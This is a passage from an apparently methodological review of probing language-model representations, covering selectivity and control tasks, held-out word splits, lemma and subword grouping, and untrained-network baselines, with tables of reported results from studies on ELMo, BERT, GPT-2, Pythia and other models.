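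Using a plain linear probe is therefore not enough to guard against memorization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the characters in words, uses a single linear layer without a constant on the grounds that it has the lowest possible capacity for memorization. But dropping the constant only reduces the number of words that the probe is guaranteed to fit from d + 1 to d. A much stronger safeguard is that no word type in the study's test set occurs in training.

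Linear probes keep their selectivity advantage over MLPs when moving from ELMo to transformers, with exceptions. Li and Subramani compared linear probes with MLPs of 64 hidden units on inflection. At layer 0 of BERT-Base, the linear probe had 93% accuracy and a selectivity of 35 points, while the MLP had 94% accuracy and a selectivity of 14 points. The linear probe was at least as selective as the MLP in most of their models and languages, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B in English, the MLP was more selective at every depth they report.

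### How selectivity reverses the order of two layers

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers not only with each other but also with Proj0, a baseline in which an untrained network of the same type processes ELMo's trained word embeddings. The embeddings in Proj0 still carry what ELMo learned about individual words, while the layers that mix in the context have random weights. For linear probes on parts of speech, with the random-tag accuracies obtained by subtraction, the results were:

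| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, lower layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, upper layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher in the lower layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher in the upper layer, because accuracy on the control task's random tags drops by 6.0 points from the lower layer to the upper. This drop fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity is easier to use in the lower layer.

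Hewitt and Liang apply the same reasoning to Proj0. The upper layer beats Proj0 by only 0.3 points on the real tags, and scores 0.1 points lower with an MLP probe, which could suggest that the trained layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. But probes on the upper layer are less able to memorize, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that these probes must be relying on properties that emerged in training. The figures make this plausible but do not prove it. A probe that scores 65% on random tags can still recognize many words, and the accuracy it gains from word identity on the real task need not fall at the same rate as its accuracy on random tags.

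The result for dependency edges is also less uniform than the paper's summary, which describes the upper layer as more selective for all probes. The MLP fits that description, with selectivities of −1.0 points for the lower layer and 1.4 for the upper. The simpler bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, has selectivities of 6.7 and 6.2, so the lower layer still ranks higher.

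Selectivity can be negative because the control task can be easier than the real one. A probe that memorizes words can follow the rule "always attach this word to the first word", but real dependencies vary from sentence to sentence. In the example of 500 nouns, a probe at layer 0 scores 80% on subjects and objects and 100% on random labels, for a selectivity of −20 points. A selectivity of zero can therefore mean different things on different tasks.

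ELMo is a recurrent network from 2018. Each layer processes the sentence one word at a time, in both directions, and carries a running summary from word to word instead of using attention as a transformer does. The comparison shows that the control can reverse a ranking, but because ELMo has only two of these layers, the result can't be used to estimate how far the control would shift an emergence layer in a transformer.

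### Is memorization a fault?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against using selectivity to choose probes. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between the label and the vector, which is how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe's error gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe available. There is also no need to ask whether the model encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the vectors.

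Pimentel and colleagues also argue that control tasks are unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task its random label is always the same. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the label from the training set for known words and the most common label for all others. Its accuracy is 1 minus the product of the share of unknown words and the error rate of always guessing the most common label, which is the ceiling given above in a different form. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing each word's label. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorization should be penalized when learning words is part of learning a language.

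One answer is that the source of the memorized information matters. A probe that finds nouns grouped together in a model's embeddings shows that the model has learned something about nouns. But if the embeddings only distinguish words from one another, the probe has to learn that "dog" is a noun from its training labels, which come from the person who labelled the data. Coin-flip labels are a clear example of this second case, since no model could have learned them in advance. Pimentel and colleagues would reply that the vectors contain information about the label in both cases. That is correct, but it makes mutual information a poor guide to what the model has learned.

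Pimentel and colleagues' own theory also gives little support to the idea that concepts emerge at particular layers. They assume that a model never produces exactly the same vector for two different contexts. An ideal probe could then recover the whole sentence from any vector that depends on it, and the vectors could contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does. In a BERT-style model, such a probe would find every contextual concept at layer 1, as soon as attention has brought in the other words. Studies of where a concept emerges are therefore about how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not attempt one.

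The two papers also disagree about what probe errors show. Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP often mislabelled singular proper nouns as plural when they ended in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", and that the linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspected that the MLP combined separate clues for plurals and proper nouns in a way that did not reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues responded that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe must misrepresent the model more often. But the MLP's overall accuracy was 97.3% and the linear probe's was 97.2%, so this example is weak evidence for either view.

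They also reject the ELMo comparison. They argue that because an MLP fails to separate the upper layer from the baseline, a still stronger probe is needed, and that the linear result shows only that the information may be more accessible in the trained network. Accessibility is what matters in a layer-wise study, so the linear result remains relevant there even if they are right. Their objection is strongest when the question is whether the information is present at all. Type-level embeddings already resolve most of the uncertainty about parts of speech in all eleven languages they studied, so a good tagger's heavy reliance on words is no cause for suspicion.

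### Does control accuracy depend on the probe or the model?

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn, since the model does not contain the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy therefore depends on the probe alone. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method on the smallest GPT-2. The prompting method gives the model a sentence followed by the word in question, and the model has to produce the word's tag as its next token. The model's weights stay frozen, but the researchers train a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors that steers it towards the task.

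They ran all three methods on real and random part-of-speech tags, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with all its weights reset to random values. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

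On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, about 20 points, compared with 24 for the MLP and 41 for the linear probe. By this measure, it is the method most prone to memorizing. But on the untrained model, prompting barely does better than always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least on its own. Prompting therefore ranks last on selectivity and first on the untrained-model control, while the linear probe ranks above the MLP on both.

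Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by pointing to the random tags. All three methods learn these tags much less well from the untrained model, although the methods have not changed. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so it is not a pure measure of a probe's power.

This does not undermine the comparison of ELMo's layers, because the probe there is the same throughout and differences in control accuracy are supposed to come from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang themselves say that accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. But the GPT-2 experiment does show that a selectivity of 20 points cannot be used to judge a probe without considering the model and layer.

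Whether control accuracy is higher for untrained models than for trained ones also depends on what "untrained" means. Proj0 had the highest control accuracy among the ELMo vectors, but the untrained GPT-2 had lower control accuracy than the trained one. Proj0 keeps trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues randomized GPT-2's embeddings too. The architectures and probes also differ, so the embeddings may not explain the whole difference.

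### Selectivity layer by layer in transformers

The tables of Li and Subramani allow a comparison across transformers of very different sizes. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy on English inflection gives the linear probes' accuracy on random labels (%):

| Model | Vector width | Layer 0 | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 34.2 |
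| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 71.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 64.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 80.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 85.6 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 42.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

Memorization is easiest at layer 0 in all of these models, and it generally works better there in wider ones, as the separability argument predicts. The models also differ in other ways, such as which words their tokenizers split, and at layer 0 a probe cannot tell apart two words that end in the same token. But the trend with width is strong enough to make old results a poor guide to wider models. A linear probe that memorized a modest share of a dataset on BERT may memorize nearly all of it on a model with vectors five times as wide.

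The best layer is usually deeper when the control is taken into account. Li and Subramani report results at five depths for each of 20 models in English. For the linear probe for inflection, selectivity peaks deeper than accuracy in 15 of the models. It peaks at a shallower depth in four, including both versions of Llama, and at the same depth in one. Many of the accuracy peaks are less than a point above the next-best depth, so the size of the shift in any one model means little.

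A later peak in selectivity is also only weak evidence that the concept emerges later. In Llama-3.1-8B, selectivity gains 47.5 points between layer 0 and a quarter of the way through the model, and 41.6 of those points come from the drop in accuracy on random labels. When accuracy on the real task is high at every layer, the selectivity curve is mostly the word-identity curve turned upside down. It shows where memorization becomes harder, and it would have a similar shape for any concept with a flat accuracy curve. Plotting real-task and random-label accuracy separately avoids this confusion.

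Low selectivity at an early layer shows that the probe could have reached much of its score by memorizing the real labels, but it does not prove that the probe did so. The probe may instead have found a general pattern in the real labels that random labels lack.

A probe can have high selectivity without any contextual information. The linear probe for inflection has a selectivity of 35 points at layer 0 of BERT-Base, where the vectors contain only the token and its position. Most of this must come from type-level information, such as similarities between the embeddings of plural nouns. High selectivity at layer 0 would be good evidence that a concept like "names an animal" is available there, but a selective probe for "is the subject" could still be relying on the tendency of words for people and animals to be subjects.

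A different way of randomizing the labels can deal with such tendencies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate "recovering" from failed hidden states, taken from different positions in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, just as the original control task does for all occurrences of a word. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate and leaves nothing else for the probe to learn.

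The study measures performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so differences between positions cannot explain their scores.

The same shuffle would work for words that occur often enough. For the 500 nouns, it would mean shuffling the labels "subject" and "object" among the occurrences of each noun, so that a noun that is a subject 80% of the time keeps that proportion. A probe at layer 0 would then score about 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels, for a selectivity of zero. Any clear advantage on the real labels in a higher layer would have to come from the context. The shuffle would be useless for "names an animal", because nearly all occurrences of a noun have the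 same label.

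## What happens when the test words were never in the training set?

In a held-out word split, no word labelled in the test set is also labelled in the training set, so a memorized list of training words and their labels doesn't cover any test word. In the example with 500 nouns and coin-flip labels, a probe at layer 0 scored 100% on new sentences. If the experimenter removes 100 of the nouns and all their sentences from the training data, the probe will score about 50% on those 100.

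Keeping test words out of the training set does not remove type-level information, and how much memorization it prevents depends on whether "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" count as one word or three.

### Word pairs and the origin of the term

The term "lexical memorization" comes from Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They studied classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". Each classifier received a vector for each word, built from the word's contexts in Wikipedia. Levy and colleagues define lexical memorization as learning that a specific word in a specific slot strongly indicates the label. For example, if most training pairs that end in "animal" are positive, a classifier can accept every such pair, whatever the first word is.

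Classifiers trained only on the identity of the second word in each pair reached an F1 score of 0.960 on BLESS, a dataset of 14,547 noun pairs, under a random split. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Adding the word vectors did not improve the score on BLESS, but it raised F1 by between 0.07 and 0.16 on four other datasets.

They then divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, and discarded every pair that mixed the two, about half of the data. The best F1 on BLESS fell to 0.665, and on the other datasets it fell by 0.03 to 0.05. These drops are only a rough measure of memorization, because the new split also changed the test pairs and left fewer pairs for training.

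Even when tested on words that were not in the training set, the classifiers had not learned the relation between the two words in a pair. In four of the five datasets, a classifier given only the second word came within 0.05 of the best result. Levy and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal", and the classifiers accepted these almost as often as the correct pairs. They had learned that "animal" is a typical category word, partly from its contexts, since category words often follow words like "other" or "any". This type-level information extends to category words outside the training data.

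Levy and colleagues trace the failure to the form of the classifier. A linear classifier on two word vectors adds one score for the first word and one for the second, so

score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(banana, animal) + score(cat, fruit)

If the probe accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the wrong pairs. Holding out words cannot prevent this error.

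*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) probes vectors that represent whole sentences with ten tasks, some of which use held-out words. In the tasks on the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject and the number of the object, each target form occurs in only one of the training, validation and test sets. For example, if "sensed" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is not the main verb of any test sentence.

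The other words in the sentence can still reveal the answer. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number, against a chance level of 50%. Conneau and colleagues explain that a sentence with a past-tense main verb often contains other past-tense verbs. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb had the sentence's most common tense. Holding out the target words is therefore a weak control for probes that average over all positions in a sentence. It works better for a probe trained on one position at layer 0, where the neighbouring words cannot affect the vector.

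### Four ways to divide a vocabulary

Suppose a probe has to decide whether a noun names an animal, and the dataset contains twelve nouns. Six name animals (dog, dogs, wolf, trout, catfish, swordfish) and six do not (table, tables, chair, bag, suitcase, briefcase). The tokenizer keeps eight whole and splits the other four into "cat" + "fish", "sword" + "fish", "suit" + "case" and "brief" + "case". The probe reads the layer-0 vector at the last token of each word, in a model without position vectors.

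- A split by word type puts each spelling on one side only.
- A split by lemma keeps all inflected forms of a dictionary word together.
- A split by shared subword keeps words together if they have a token in common.
- A split by cluster groups words with similar vectors and holds out whole groups.

The table lists six training words for each split, and the other six words form the test set. It also gives the expected accuracy of three hypothetical probes. The first recognizes only exact tokens from its training data and guesses on the rest. The second also treats inflected forms of the same word alike. The third gives each test word the label of the most similar training word.

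| Split | Training words | Exact tokens only | Tokens and inflections | Most similar word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word type | dog, trout, catfish, table, bag, suitcase | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Lemma | wolf, trout, catfish, chair, bag, suitcase | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Lemma and subword | dog, dogs, trout, table, tables, bag | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Cluster | dog, dogs, wolf, table, tables, chair | 50% | 50% | probably high |

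Under the split by word type, "swordfish" is a new word, but its last token is "fish", so its vector is identical to that of "catfish" in the training set. "Briefcase" likewise has the same vector as "suitcase". The first probe gets these two test words right and guesses the other four, so its expected score is 4 out of 6. A probe that also links "dogs" to "dog" and "tables" to "table" has an expected score of 5 out of 6. Splitting by lemma removes this advantage, but test and training words can still share tokens.

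A subword split alone would not be enough either, because "dog" and "dogs" are each a single token and share no pieces. The two criteria work best together. In a real vocabulary, though, common pieces such as "s" and "er" appear in so many unrelated words that grouping by every shared piece could put most of the vocabulary in one group. At layer 0, grouping words by their last token is enough, because that token is the probe's only input. Restricting the dataset to single-token words is simpler still, but it excludes many long and rare words.

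Shared tokens can also lower a probe's accuracy. If the tokenizer ends both "salmon" and "cinnamon" in "mon", a probe that learned the label of one at layer 0 will be wrong about the other.

*Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022) splits data by cluster, using a method that would also work for words. It sorts search queries into five groups with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. The model trains on four groups and is tested on the fifth, and the procedure repeats until every group has been the test set.

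In a layer-wise study, the choice of vectors for clustering can bias the comparison between layers. If the vectors come from layer 0 of the model under study, the split removes the neighbours a layer-0 probe would rely on, so layer 0 may look worse than layers that group words differently. Using vectors from a separate model reduces this bias.

A low score on a cluster split can also mean that the training words were too uniform to teach the task. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) checked for this in hate-speech detection, after a split based on models' internal features had caused large drops in performance. Models trained on the hardest split did about as well on an independent test set as models trained on a random split, so the training data were informative enough and the drops came from harder test data. A probing study can run the same check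 by setting aside a random sample of words as a test set before clustering the rest.

Even a cluster split does not remove all type-level information. "Trout" shares contexts with "dog" that it does not share with "table", so a probe trained on words for dogs, wolves and furniture will probably classify many words for fish correctly.

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the right split depends on what the evaluation is for. To rule out memorized word lists, grouping by lemma and last token is a reasonable default, because it removes exact copies and inflected variants of training words from the test set without making the task much harder in other ways. A cluster split is more useful for testing how well the probe's rule generalizes.

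All of these splits reduce the number of independent test cases. A layer-0 probe makes the same prediction for every occurrence of a noun, so 100 held-out nouns with 20 sentences each give only 100 independent test cases. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is therefore about 4 points, compared with 0.9 if all 2,000 examples were treated as independent. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because they use the same words, but a difference of a point or two can easily come from the choice of held-out nouns. Repeating the probe with several random divisions of the vocabulary shows how much the results depend on that choice.

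### How much do variants of the same word add?

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how grouping variants affects probes of the Pythia models. They probed the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Like the embedding table, it has one row for each vocabulary item. For each of 35 word categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, they trained a linear probe to separate tokens in that category, such as nouns for animals, from all others.

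The first split assigned two-thirds of the rows to training at random. Pythia's vocabulary can contain several tokens for one word, such as "dog" with and without a leading space, and "Dog". As a result, 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens, or 37%, had a variant of the same lemma in the training set. The probes were then repeated with all variants of each lemma on the same side of the split.

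In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy over the 35 categories fell from 0.874 to 0.841. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on tokens inside and outside the category, and guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-1B, the median fell by 0.060. One category in Pythia-160M, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500. It had only 24 tokens from 14 lemmas. He and colleagues conclude that its earlier score came from having variants of the same lemma on both sides of the split.

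The small drop in the median suggests that most of what these probes learned extends to new words. But the split groups only variants in capitalization and spacing, so "dog" can be in the training set and "dogs" in the test set. Grouping inflections as well might lower the scores further.

The study tracks the table across training checkpoints and does not compare layers, so it does not estimate how far lemma grouping would move an emergence layer. Grouping barely changed when the categories emerged during training. By the study's criterion, all 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000 under the random split, and 34 did under the grouped split.

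Grouping also lowered the probe's score more at the end of training than early on. With other random divisions of the tokens, the median difference between the two splits was within 0.005 of zero at steps 256 and 512, but about 0.04 at the final checkpoint. This is probably because a variant in the training set only helps once the model has given the variants similar rows. The same could happen across layers. If the early layers bring "Dog" and "dog" closer together, a probe that has memorized one will classify the other better, and its accuracy will rise even though the model has computed nothing new about animals.

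### Near-copies with opposite labels

Variants of a word usually share a label in a task like "names an animal", so they raise the probe's score. Yen (2026) found in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that near-copies with opposite labels lower it, when probing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for conflicts between a text and what the model had memorized. Each training example had two versions, one that agreed with the known answer and one that contradicted it with a substituted name or other entity.

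Yen first divided the examples at random, which often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8 the probe scored 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When both members were in the same set, it scored 56%.

The low score makes sense if the two versions have almost the same vector at layer 8. The probe would then learn the label of the training version, apply it to the test version, and be wrong. With 80% of the examples in training, a probe that always did this when a test example's partner was in training, and guessed otherwise, would score about 10%.

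This leak can make a concept seem to emerge later than it does, because it lowers accuracy most in layers where the two versions are hard to tell apart and only slightly once they are easy to separate. Yen concludes that accuracy under such a split can't be used to choose a layer.

The two sentences in each moral pair that Reblitz-Richardson used differ by one word and have opposite labels, so both should stay on the same side of the train/test split. Related examples can also be separated when the split holds out words. If the task is to tell singular from plural, a split by word type may put "dog" in the training set and "dogs" in the test set, though they have similar vectors and opposite labels. Splitting by lemma keeps them together, which prevents the leak whether it would have raised or lowered the score.

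### How the layer curve changes

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, compared layer curves for BERT-Base under ordinary and more difficult splits. They trained a small non-linear probe on easy examples and tested it on hard ones, using several definitions of difficulty. One definition is closely related to word memorization. For part-of-speech tagging, an example was easy if the word had its most frequent tag from the training text, and hard otherwise. If "love" is usually a verb in that text, the probe is trained only on its uses as a verb and tested on its uses as a noun.

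A probe trained only on easy examples and tested on unusual uses had very low accuracy in the first layers and much higher accuracy in later ones. Across the layers, it scored 23 to 42 points below a probe trained and tested on the full data. A control probe, trained on all examples and given the same hard test, scored 11 to 35 points below the full-data probe, so the unusual uses are difficult even for a probe trained on such cases. As a share of the control's accuracy, the loss from training only on easy examples was greatest in the early layers, though Kunz and Kuhlmann found this pattern less clear in absolute points.

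These curves suggest that much of the early accuracy on parts of speech comes from each word's usual tag. With a fixed accuracy threshold, the concept would emerge later on the hard examples than on ordinary text. But the hard examples are a harsher test than a held-out word split. A probe that has memorized "love" as a verb mislabels it here, whereas it would have no memorized tag for a held-out word. The hard examples also penalize type-level information, which would often give the correct tag for a new word. The 23 to 42 points therefore probably overstate how much accuracy would drop if words were held out.

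Other definitions of difficulty gave very different curves. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, part-of-speech accuracy was mostly only 1 or 2 points below the control. When they held out the examples that classifiers had been slowest to learn, accuracy kept falling in the higher layers, although syntactic probes usually do best in the middle layers. Halving the training set lowered accuracy by at most about one point, so having fewer examples does not alone explain the large drops.

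A pure held-out word split should lower probe accuracy most at layer 0, where probes learn random labels most easily. If a concept is said to emerge at the first layer where accuracy passes a threshold, the split should therefore delay that layer more than it moves the layer of peak accuracy. The size of the delay depends on how much information about the concept the embeddings already contain.

A researcher can measure how much accuracy is lost on held-out words with a single probe per layer and two test sets. Both sets contain new sentences, but one uses words that were labelled in the training data and the other uses held-out words. Because the same probe is tested on both, differences in training data cannot affect the gap in accuracy, whereas they could in the comparison by Levy and colleagues. Rotating which words are held out, so that each word is sometimes in the training data and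 sometimes not, ensures that the gap does not come from one set of words being harder.

### Why a new word is not entirely new

The main limitation of holding out test words is that they are missing from the probe's training set but usually not from the model's, so the model already gives "goat" an embedding close to those of other animals.

A simplified calculation shows how little similarity a probe needs. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part points in one direction for all animals and in the opposite direction for all other words. The individual parts are random and unrelated to the label. If s is the cosine similarity between two words with the same label, and the probe has fitted n training words in d dimensions, then

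accuracy on new words ≈ Φ( s/(1 − s) · √(n·d) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 training words and 768 dimensions, this gives:

| Similarity s | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 73% |
| 0.002 | 89% |
| 0.004 | 99% |

Two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so a similarity of 0.004 would be too small to detect in any single pair of words. The probe can use it because the part the words share adds up over 500 training words, while the parts specific to each word largely cancel out. With real embeddings, a probe may need much more similarity than this, because fish, birds and mammals form separate groups and words also resemble one another in ways unrelated to the label.

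The formula also implies that held-out accuracy depends on the number of training words and the width of the model. With 100 training words instead of 500, the 89% in the table becomes 71%. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the 73% becomes 92%. Two studies that both hold out words could find different emergence layers for the same concept because one uses more training words or a wider model.

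As with selectivity, high accuracy on new words at layer 0 is good evidence for "names an animal" but not for "is the subject". Even if "chef" is not in the training data, a probe can learn from "baker" and "teacher" that such words tend to be subjects, so it may still reach a threshold at layer 0. Testing the same noun in both roles, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did, controls for this tendency directly. A later section describes how to remove type-level information by subtracting what the embedding layer already provides.

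### Words that are new to the model as well

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied small transformers whose training text did not contain the test words. The models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, were trained on artificial text in which each invented noun had a fixed shape but varying colours and textures. A typical sentence was "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is the shape of every blicket. The training text contained 32 nouns, and eight others were reserved for testing.

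In the largest models, a linear probe identified the correct shape for a trained noun with 83 to 87% accuracy at layer 1 and 99.2% at layer 6. The models also preferred the correct shape for trained nouns every time. For new nouns, they chose the correct shape over another one 50 to 52% of the time, which is chance level.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the shape of each new noun was arbitrary and neither the training text nor the test question indicated it. No learner could have been expected to do better than chance. A further test first gave the models one example sentence with the new noun. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but the example helped almost as much when the question was about a different new noun. This is stronger evidence that the models did not connect the example to the noun.

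The probe had no new nouns to classify. Its 80 test items contained at most 32 different nouns, so a probe could learn which shape went with each noun unless cross-validation kept all items with the same noun in one fold. Cacioli cites the drop to 11.5% accuracy with shuffled labels as evidence against memorization. But if the shuffle gave different labels to two items with the same noun, recognizing the noun would not have helped, and the low score would not rule out memorization. A comparison with models trained on text without a consistent shape pattern is more useful. In those models, the probe reached 83% at layer 1 and about 87% in later layers. This suggests that noun identity could account for much of the early score, and that the rise to 99.2% reflects something learned by the models trained with a consistent pattern.

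A better test would fit the probe on some of the 32 trained nouns and test it on the rest. There were only ten shapes, so several nouns shared each one. If a probe trained on some of the "mundi" nouns also recognized the others, it could not have done so by memorizing its training nouns. The model would have to represent the "mundi" nouns' common shape in a similar way.

Cacioli also found that the new nouns had almost identical vectors at layer 6, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Replacing the new nouns' embeddings with those of trained nouns lowered the figure to 0.735. The later layers could therefore process the nouns normally, but the untrained embeddings gave them almost no information to tell the nouns apart. A probe that succeeds on a held-out word like "goat" benefits from that word's trained embedding.

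## How well do probes do on an untrained network?

A probe often scores far above guessing on a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) reached 93.7% on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained recurrent network, compared with about 97% for the best of their trained networks. The untrained network has learned nothing about language, so the probe's score must come from the words in the sentence and how the architecture mixes them.

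An untrained baseline is the same probe run on the same architecture with some or all of the weights random. Comparing the probe's scores at each layer of the trained and untrained networks gives an idea of how much the trained network's scores depend on training, although the gap is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Which weights to randomize

Three versions of the baseline are common. They differ in what they leave for the probe to use.

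| Baseline | What the probe can use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings alone | The identity of the word | How far does memorizing words get the probe? |
| All weights random | The identity of the word and, more faintly, of its neighbours | How far do the words and the architecture get it without any training? |
| Trained embeddings under random blocks | The same, plus type-level information | Do the trained layers add anything to the trained embeddings? |

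A block here is one layer's attention and MLP. With random embeddings, "dog" and "goat" have unrelated vectors, so a probe for "names an animal" can memorize "dog" but learns nothing from it about "goat". Random blocks above those embeddings mix in some information about neighbouring words, so a nearby "barked" may help the probe. With trained embeddings, "goat" is already close to "dog" before any block has run.

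Probes on a trained network might outperform probes on a fully random network but not probes on a network with trained embeddings and random blocks. This would mean that training put the concept into the embeddings and added little in the blocks, which is a reasonable result for "names an animal". Whether a word "is the subject" depends on the sentence, so for that concept probes on the trained network should outperform both baselines at some layer.

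Studies use the names of these baselines loosely. For example, "random embeddings" can mean one fixed random vector per word type, which a probe can memorize, or a fresh vector for every occurrence, which carries no word identity. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) plots the accuracy of probes trained on random embeddings or random labels across the layers of Llama-3-8B and several Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) used the trained embedding layer alone and a fully random BERT as baselines. Fine-tuning mostly lowered scores on linguistic tasks by 0.5 to 2%, much less than the gap between the full model and either baseline.

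### Why random layers keep the word readable

Attention and MLP layers with random weights remove surprisingly little information about which word is present. A rough calculation for a model the size of BERT-Base or the smallest GPT-2 shows why.

These models have vectors of 768 numbers and usually start with weights of standard deviation 0.02. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), which trains only the input and output tables around frozen random layers, uses even smaller values for the feed-forward weights. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each vector to a variance of about 1. Attention then computes a query and a key at each position, and each number in them has a variance of

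768 · 0.02² ≈ 0.31

Attention computes a score for each query and key by multiplying them number by number, adding up the 64 products and dividing by √64. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √64 · 0.31 / √64, or about 0.31. After the softmax, most positions get a weight within about a third of the average weight.

Attention with random weights is close to a plain average over the visible positions. The average of 25 unrelated vectors is about a fifth as long as each of them, and in a BERT-style model it is nearly the same at every position. Adding it to the residual stream shifts all the vectors in roughly the same direction, and the word at each position is still easy to identify.

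The MLP processes each position separately. If two occurrences of "dog" have similar input vectors, their output vectors are also similar, and a wide random MLP is very unlikely to map "dog" and "table" to the same vector. Adding more random blocks gradually makes the word's identity harder to recover, but no block removes it entirely.

Training can remove information about word identity, as it did in the next-word models of Voita and colleagues. Nothing pushes an untrained network to discard that information, and they offered this as the reason untrained networks identified words better than trained ones in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

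More recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the models. A language model wrote an explanation of each direction, and an automatic test scored how well the explanation predicted where the direction was active. The scores for randomized and trained networks were often similar, especially in the larger models.

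Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over distinct tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, but in the randomized ones it was generally lower and did not grow, so many directions responded to only one or a few tokens even in the later layers. When the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, the explanations scored near chance, because there was little to explain without a consistent vector for each word.

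*Perturbation* (2026) measured transfer between pairs of text items in seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style model. Among pairs with no tokens in common, it found no pattern that recurred across the copies (p = 0.72). This small piece of evidence fits the idea that any systematic structure in a random transformer comes from shared tokens, but the study may have missed a pattern.

Heap and colleagues also found that the results depend on how the weights are randomized. They drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and on several measures these networks resembled the trained model more than Pythia's saved state from before training did. They suggest that the scale of the weights explains the difference. A paper that reports an "untrained" baseline should therefore specify how the random weights were drawn.

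### Part-of-speech tagging in recurrent networks

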